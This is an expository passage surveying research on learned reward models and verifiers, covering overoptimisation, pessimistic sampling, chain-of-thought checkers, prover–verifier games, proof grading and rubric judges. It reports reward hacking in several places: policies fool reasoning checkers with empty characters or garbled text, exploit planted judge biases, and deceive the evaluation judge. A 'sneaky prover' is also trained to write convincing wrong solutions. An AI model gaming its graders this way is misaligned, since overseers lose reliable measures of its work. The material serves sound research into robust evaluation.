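Larger reward models and more data both reduced the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

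Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the reward model learned. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons it learned from, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra text stops helping. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose predicted reward is the sum of true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward. Then true reward rises, on average, by four-fifths of any rise in predicted reward.

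Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers should therefore help. If α and β stay the same from round to round, splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but didn't test it.

The experiment measures how far the small reward models differ from the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The gold model was an imperfect copy of human judgement, and people sometimes choose an answer that only looks better.

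### How much optimisation the data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like

√(the smaller of log M and K).

The theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. Because the draws are independent, M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. No method can therefore do better on average than finding the best of those 2M, whose reward is about √(2 · log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. By a separate argument, the gain is at most √(2K) standard deviations, however much data there is.

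This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%, and doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about 10^12 comparisons. The rule also implies that K should grow like log M. Best-of-N has a divergence of roughly log N, so a developer with ten times the data can use roughly ten times as many samples.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. With noiseless labels, the advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger reward models. With noisy labels,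 log M fit slightly better for the smallest one. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but only weak evidence for the exact formula.

The peaks are also better than a developer could expect in practice, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best N. A developer who can't see the true reward might stop too early or too late. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since a reward model is useful because what it learns from comparing some letters applies to others.

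### Coverage and the best choice of N

Huang, Block and colleagues take the reward model's error as given and ask how close any method can get to a good target policy. That depends on coverage, which they measure using the ratio of the target policy's probability for an answer to the base model's. Mukherjee and colleagues limited this same ratio. Its average over the target's answers is the coverage coefficient C, and a large C means that the base model covers good answers poorly. If the target policy writes only good letters, in the same proportions as the base model, then C = 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of writing a good one.

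They prove that for every method, there are cases in which its average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

(e/4) · √C.

With e = 0.05 and C = 100, that is 0.125, however much computing time the method uses. This is because the data contains little information about answers the base model rarely writes. Two possible true rewards can both agree closely with the predictions on ordinary answers but disagree on rare ones, and no amount of sampling can show which is the real one.

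For best-of-N, they show that the shortfall is at most of the order of

C/N + e · √N,

leaving out constants and a logarithm, with rewards between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of having too few candidates, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the magnified error from the square-root bound. The table shows both for C = 10 and e = 0.01. These are rough limits on the loss, not predictions of it.

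| N | Too few candidates | Magnified error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near N = 160. At the best N, the limit shrinks like e^(2/3) as the reward model improves, while the unavoidable loss shrinks like e. For e = 0.001, the limit is about 0.01 and the unavoidable loss about 0.001. Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does this badly for every N, so the gap isn't just a weakness of the proof.

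Best-of-N has this problem because raising N, the only way to find better candidates, also lets the solver reach rarer answers, where the reward model is least reliable.

Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if the ratio of target to base probability is never much above its average. This holds when answers are simply right or wrong, because every right answer then has the same ratio, 1/p. The difficult cases are targets that make a few exceptional answers much more likely than the base does.

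### Pessimistic sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues propose an algorithm that separates the two jobs. It uses N for computing time and a second parameter, β, for caution. (This β is unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample N answers and get their predicted rewards r.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, r − λ)/β over the N answers equals 1.
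3. Go through sampled answers one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, r − λ). Return the first one accepted. If none is, return a random answer from the base model.

Suppose four equally likely answers have predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, so the method aims to return the top answer 87.5% of the time and the second 12.5% of the time. With β = 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.23 and the top three answers have probabilities of about 56%, 31% and 14%. Best-of-N would always return the top answer.

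This is a form of *pessimism*, which means not trusting a high score on an answer that the data contains little information about. A rare answer with an inflated score can win best-of-N once N is large enough for the sample to include it. Here, no answer can become more than 1/β + 1 times as likely as it was under the base model. With β = 0.1 the maximum is 11, so by the argument behind the square-root bound, the average error is at most e · √11, or about 3.3e, for any N. The usual KL penalty gives much weaker protection because it multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With the same β, that factor can reach exp(10), or about 22,000.

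The proven limit on the shortfall has three parts, again without constants:

e · √C + β · C + e^2/β.

A large β makes the method too conservative, which increases the second term, while a small β makes it rely too much on the learned reward, which increases the third. At β = e/√C all three terms are equal, and their total matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor. Achieving this takes about √C/e samples, and the guarantee still holds for larger N. True reward can nevertheless fall somewhat with more samples if the method was initially doing better than the guarantee. The best β depends on C and e, which a developer usually doesn't know.

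### What the experiments found

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions with known answers, so they could compare the predicted reward with actual correctness. The table gives results on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, for two small base models and four reward models. Each figure is the change in accuracy compared with a single unselected answer. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

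| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9% | −5.6% | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6% | +4.1% | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-RM | +12.0% | +12.1% | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| ArmoRM | +12.4% | +13.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers gave lower accuracy than not choosing at all. As the number of answers grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The pessimistic method avoided this drop in accuracy.

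With the stronger reward models, pessimism helped little or not at all, and with ArmoRM on Mistral-7B it made results clearly worse. On one problem the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so there were no inflated scores to guard against and pessimism could only make the results worse.

The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring, since their theory predicts that best-of-N is already close to optimal with such scoring. A small trial on open-ended instructions, where the theory leaves more room for improvement, was too noisy to show which method was better. The experiments therefore support using pessimism to protect against a poor reward model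 or a badly chosen N, but don't yet show that it can beat a well-tuned best-of-N.

### What changes for a solver

With an exact checker, data only makes a solver faster. A learned reward makes the correctness of the answers depend on data too, because data reduces the reward model's error e and improves the base model's coverage of good answers.

Suppose training raises the probability of a good answer from 2^(−20) to 2^(−10), a saving of ten bits. This shortens the search, which is the only benefit if the checker is exact. If the reward is learned, C also falls from 2^20 to 2^10, so e · √C falls from 1,024e to 32e. For e = 0.001, the guaranteed limit on the loss falls from about 1.02, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1, to about 0.03. This assumes that e stays the same. A developer would have to check that, because e is an average over the base model's own answers and training has changed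 those.

The extra reliability also takes more computing time. With C = 1,024, a solver with an exact checker needs about 1,024 samples on average, while the pessimistic method needs on the order of √C/e samples to reach its guarantee, or 32,000 when e = 0.001.

With a learned reward, more computing time can also make the result worse. A solver that has found a valid proof loses nothing by searching for another hour. But a solver that has found a good letter with a score of 0.80 may later find a poor one with a score of 0.95 and replace the good one. In Achille and Soatto's theory of graded rewards, a solver stops because computing time costs money, but a solver with a learned reward may need to stop even if computing time is free.

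Universal search is especially exposed to this because it considers so many candidates. For scores between 0 and 1, the square-root bound becomes useless once N reaches 1/e^2, which is 400 for e = 0.05 and a million for e = 0.001. There can be about a million programs of up to 20 bits, and Levin search tries them all. If it kept the output with the highest learned score, it could easily choose one from a short program that scored well because of an error in the reward model.

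These results still treat learning and search partly separately. Huang, Block and colleagues start from a finished reward model, while Aouad and colleagues relate the amount of preference data to the amount of optimisation but leave out how long a solver takes to find a good answer. Neither theory covers a solver that decides, while working on a problem, whether to spend the next hour searching or asking a person to compare two more answers.

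### Learned and checked rewards on the same tasks

Practitioners generally prefer to score outputs with a program rather than a learned reward when they can choose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, gives the usual reasons. A program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run and is harder to exploit. The guide advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, and to keep learned rewards for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness.

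Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested part of this advice in *From Accuracy to Robustness* by training the same model on the same mathematics problems with different checkers. The learned checkers had an easier task than a model of people's preferences, because they were given the reference answer and only had to determine whether the trained model's answer was equivalent. The results may therefore understate the risks of a reward learned from preferences.

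The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct ones on average. The researchers built a hybrid in which a small language model, used without further training, rechecked every answer that the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid. The recheck increased training time by about a quarter.

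Huang, Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the policy trained with this better checker peaked at only 55.6. They found that fine-tuned checkers were more vulnerable to reward hacking, which they detected by comparing the training rewards with separate verdicts from GPT-4o.

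Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared checkers trained in different ways and found that accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to what happened once a policy began to optimise against them. This complicates an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues, who had weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out data hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and training data. Their reward models, though, were all of one type and learned from the same gold scores.

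Checkers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Those that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a policy trained with one of them showed no sign of hacking.

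## Learning a checker for chains of reasoning

A checker that grades a fixed set of answers well can still fail once a model starts optimising against it, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues found with their fine-tuned checkers. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study this problem for checkers that read reasoning one step at a time. They calculate how many examples a learner needs, which can change enormously when the checker must handle reasoning chosen to fool it.

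Balcan and colleagues study a checker that receives a problem and the steps so far, and returns yes if the newest step follows from what came before. It accepts the written chain of steps, called a trace, if every step gets a yes. Otherwise, the first no marks the first faulty step. The learner chooses the checker using a known set of checkers, H, and Balcan and colleagues assume that one checker in H is always right.

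### Simple checkers

A *simple checker* only has to do well on traces from one source, such as a particular model working on a particular collection of problems. The learner gets a sample of traces, each labelled with its first faulty step or as correct, and picks any checker in H that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, that checker errs on at most a share ε of new traces from the same source, provided the sample contains

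(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

traces. To prove this, take a checker that errs on more than a share ε of traces. It agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying by |H| limits the chance that any such checker survives, and at the stated sample size this product is below δ.

Suppose a step in an algebra problem can use any of 20 rules, some valid and some not, and H has one checker for each possible set of accepted rules. H then has 2^20, or about a million, checkers. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, about 370 labelled traces are enough.

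### Why search undermines a simple checker

This guarantee is an average over traces from the original source. Suppose one trace in 1,000 divides both sides of an equation by something that might be zero, and that this is its only mistake. A sample of 370 traces has no such step 69% of the time, so the learner may pick a checker that accepts the step. That lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the 5% allowance.

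Suppose a solver uses this checker on a hard problem. It writes a correct solution once in 100,000 tries and one with the faulty division once in 1,000. The checker accepts both and rejects everything else, so the first trace to pass is wrong 99% of the time.

The checker's feedback also changes the traces a model produces. Balcan and colleagues point out that if the checker rejects the fifth step, a model will naturally replace that step and try again. The new trace no longer comes from the source the checker learned from. Training the model also changes the source, by making accepted traces more common.

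Experiments with *process reward models*, language models that score individual steps, show the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against one of these models with GRPO. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain came from wording. In another experiment, using step scores to reward whole answers cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. The labels can also be wrong, although the theory assumes they are perfect. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of about 20% for PRM800K, a widely used set of step-by-step judgements.

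### Trustable checkers

For at least a fraction 1 − ε of problems, a *trustable checker* must reject every faulty trace, no matter what produced it. It therefore still works if the solver changes how it reasons, as long as the problems come from the same source. To learn such a checker, Balcan and colleagues assume access to a reference solver that supplies correct traces.

First suppose that each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner gets all of them. Any departure from these traces is a mistake, so the learner can generate its own faulty examples by replacing each correct step with every other possible step. For one correct trace of ten steps and 20 rules, that gives 10 · 19 = 190 faulty beginnings. Every faulty trace for that problem starts with one of them, so a checker that rejects all 190 can't accept any faulty trace. The sample size is the same as before but now counts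 problems, so about 370 problems are enough.

This construction requires a finite set of possible steps. In practice the set must also be small, because a 20-token sentence from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^100 forms, far too many to list. The checker also rejects valid proofs that the reference solver wouldn't produce, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to discover new proofs.

If a problem has many correct traces, the learner may get only one, chosen at random. The learner keeps every checker in H that accepts all the examples, and accepts a new trace only if all the remaining checkers accept it. The perfect checker is always among them, so the learner never accepts a faulty trace on any problem. In the algebra example, the learner accepts a rule only after it has appeared in a correct trace. A valid rule that occurs in 1% of correct traces has a 0.7% chance of being absent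 from 500 examples.

The table uses the same million checkers, ε = 5% and δ = 1%. In the last two rows, the checker may also reject up to η = 10% of a problem's correct traces.

| Checker | Training data | Sufficient number of examples | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Traces with their first faulty step | (ln\|H\| + ln(1/δ)) / ε | 370 |
| Trustable | Problems with all their correct traces | (ln\|H\| + ln(1/δ)) / ε | 370 |
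| Trustable, any H | One random correct trace per problem | (\|H\| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε) | 145 million |
| Trustable, H contains every combination of its checkers | One random correct trace per problem | (ln\|H\| + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε) | 3,700 |

The algebra checkers belong in the last row, because the rules that any two of them share form the rule set of another checker in H. But some sets of checkers need a number of examples proportional to |H|. Suppose all possible traces are divided into 1,000 equal blocks, one of which is faulty, and each checker rejects a different block. A correct trace shows only that its own block is sound, so 250 examples show that at most 250 blocks are sound. To accept half the correct traces, the learner must accept about 250 of the other 750 blocks, with no information about which is faulty. About a third of the time, these include the faulty block.

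A trustable checker can also greatly shorten the solver's search. If a problem has just one correct trace and the checker rejects the first departure from it, the solver can try each possible first step until one passes, then do the same for the second step, and so on. With ten steps and 20 possible rules at each step, this takes at most 200 checks, although there are about 10^13 possible traces. The solver can't rely on this method if the checker only has to reject wrong traces once they are finished.

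The weakest assumption is that H contains a perfect checker. Nobody can confirm this when H is a set of neural networks, or run each new trace through every network that fits the data. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that any trained checker is trustable.

### Learning while the solver adapts

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) let the traces arrive in any order, even one chosen in response to the checker's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, and the learner tries to keep its total number of mistakes low.

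If both kinds of mistakes are acceptable, the checker can follow the majority of the candidates in H that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates the checker makes at most 19 mistakes. A checker that may never accept a faulty step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it, and each false rejection may eliminate only one candidate. The table applies the paper's general limit to a million candidates.

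| Faulty traces the checker may accept while learning | Total mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Allowing one or two false acceptances therefore makes learning far cheaper, provided an expert catches them before they do harm.

Such a checker can greatly improve a weak solver. A model that gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time completes a correct trace once in 10 billion tries. If a perfect checker tests every step and the model retries each one until it passes, the model needs about 100 single-step tries in total. Balcan and colleagues prove a similar gain for learned checkers, with the final error rate depending on how many faulty steps the checker accepts during learning. They assume that every accepted partial trace can lead to a full solution, so the expert has to judge whether a step makes progress as well as whether it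 is logically valid.

A checker trained on recordings of an expert's verdicts may reject a correct step that the expert accepted, and the solver may then try a step that never appeared in the recordings. Balcan and colleagues construct cases where this makes the checker accept faulty steps much more often than one trained on the same number of examples with live feedback from the expert.

### Proving answers to a fixed checker

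A developer can avoid learning a checker by training the solver to supply evidence that a simple program can check. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to give both an answer and a proof of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a fixed program questions the model about each answer, so users don't have to rely on the model's average accuracy.

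Suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36. A program can confirm that 12 divides both, but it also has to rule out a larger common divisor. If the output also includes the equation 48 − 36 = 12, the proof is complete, because any number that divides both 48 and 36 also divides their difference, and so can't be larger than 12.

Training changes how often the model's proofs pass, which a developer can measure on new problems, but not what a pass means. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that the checkers in this approach are hand-crafted. The checker supplies the ground truth, so the method works only for tasks where someone can write one, which rules out the letter to the tenant.

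### Prover–verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains the solver, or prover, and the checker against each other. The prover must write correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong but convincing ones in its "sneaky" role. A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the checker's score. The checker learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the sneaky prover supplies misleading examples that a simple checker's training data may lack.

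The paper calls a prover checkable if its solutions are always correct and convincing, and no sneaky prover from the same family of models can get a wrong solution accepted. This is weaker than trustability because a larger model might find a trick that no prover in the family can. The reward depends on ground truth, so someone or something must determine whether each solution is correct.

Making solutions easier to check can make them less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form the checker can verify. The paper reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but its evidence for clarity is only qualitative, and it leaves tests with human readers to future work.

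### Grading proofs in ordinary language

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade informal proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had another model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. Complete, rigorous proofs got a 1, proofs with minor errors or gaps got a 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs got a 0. The checker learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the mathematician's.

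The checker could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but describing a fault that wasn't there. Mathematicians therefore graded the critiques too, and the researchers trained a second checker on those grades to judge the first one's critiques. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but those scores came from the second checker itself.

The researchers then trained a prover on the first checker's grades. The proof's grade made up 76% of the maximum reward, and the prover's assessment of its own proof made up the other 24%. If the proof was fundamentally flawed, the prover could still earn the full 24% by assessing it honestly, but it earned nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect.

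As the proofs improved, grading them by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by generating many critiques of each proof and having the second checker review the faults they listed. A proof got the lowest grade any critique gave it if the second checker confirmed enough of the critiques giving that grade, and it got a 1 if no critique found a genuine fault. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its grades agreed well with those of experts.

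If every critique misses a fault in a proof, the flawed proof becomes a training example of a perfect one. If each critique independently has a 5% chance of catching a fault, 64 critiques will all miss it about 4% of the time. If the checker can't detect the fault at all, more critiques won't help.

For its best results, the system kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 critiques or 16 rounds were complete. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The paper also compares the system with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own checker graded the proofs.

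The competition sample is too small to give a reliable error rate. Across three contests, the system fully solved 20 problems, and all 20 proofs passed every critique. If one in ten proofs that passed were wrong, 20 correct ones in a row would still occur 12% of the time.

### Rubrics and model judges

For open-ended tasks, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. The criteria for the letter might be that it states the sum owed, offers a way to pay in instalments and avoids threats. The reward can be wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves out something important.

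Gupta and Joshi report both kinds of error in studies from 2026. Compared with a panel of leading models, a weak judge wrongly gave credit 10.3% of the time and wrongly withheld it 6.8% of the time on medical rubrics. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. Eighteen judges were also tested on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, and each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria. Scores ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, and in one study nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

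A stronger grader doesn't make up for a bad rubric. In the medical experiment where a strong grader prevented the rise in wrongly credited criteria, judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Writing rubrics with access to reference answers helps. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, policies trained with such rubrics scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers.

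Researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that had no information about the judges flagged all six affected runs.

Judges that reason before giving a score can hide reward hacking. In one experiment, policies trained with them learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge the researchers used as their standard of truth. One of these policies reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. When language models provide both the reward and the final evaluation, such a result may reflect better writing or hacking, and people have to read the answers to find out which.

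### When a solver reuses accepted mistakes

A false acceptance does more damage if the system stores the answer and learns from it. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker filters them, and the system adds the accepted ones to an archive used to retrain the model.

Let M be the chance that a candidate is both valid and new, and U the chance that it is invalid. As before, T and F are the checker's true and false positive rates. When individual discoveries are rare, the expected ratio of wrong additions to new valid ones is

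F · U / (T · M).

The model finds the easy answers first, so M falls as the archive grows. The table uses U = 50%, T = 90% and F = 1%.

| Chance M that a candidate is valid and new | Share of additions that are wrong | Highest F that keeps this share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 0.002% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The checker is as good as before, but nearly all the valid answers it receives are now repeats.

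Retraining can then spread the mistakes. If each round favours archived answers by the same factor, an archived mistake becomes exponentially more likely relative to an undiscovered valid answer. A 10% advantage per round grows to a factor of almost 14,000 after 100 rounds. A penalty for drifting from a fixed base model limits this growth but doesn't remove the mistake from the archive.

The trap depends on what the system counts and stores. The formula leaves out repeated valid answers but counts every accepted wrong one, even though wrong answers also repeat over many rounds. If only 50 wrong programs can pass a test suite, an archive that stores each program once can never contain more than 50 wrong ones. The formula is more realistic for long informal proofs, where a model can keep producing new errors.

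Contamination also depends on whether the system trains on the archive or on every accepted sample. In the last row of the table, half of all candidates are still valid, so only about 1% of accepted samples are wrong. Training that counts repeats, as ordinary RLVR does, would therefore face much less contamination than training on an archive of new discoveries. The model also keeps every valid entry in the archive and includes no step for removing mistakes, but a developer who finds a flaw in the checker can fix it and recheck everything stored.

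Experiments on related loops give mixed results. With Zhang's leaky tests, the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. But Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on its own majority answers, in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, accepting a majority answer only with a Lean proof worked about as well as training on the true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 respectively. Neither experiment with majority answers used an archive like NOVA's, so they support the general concern about feedback but don't test the formula.

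Exact checking matters most when one result depends on many others. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that all of them were true would be about 5%.
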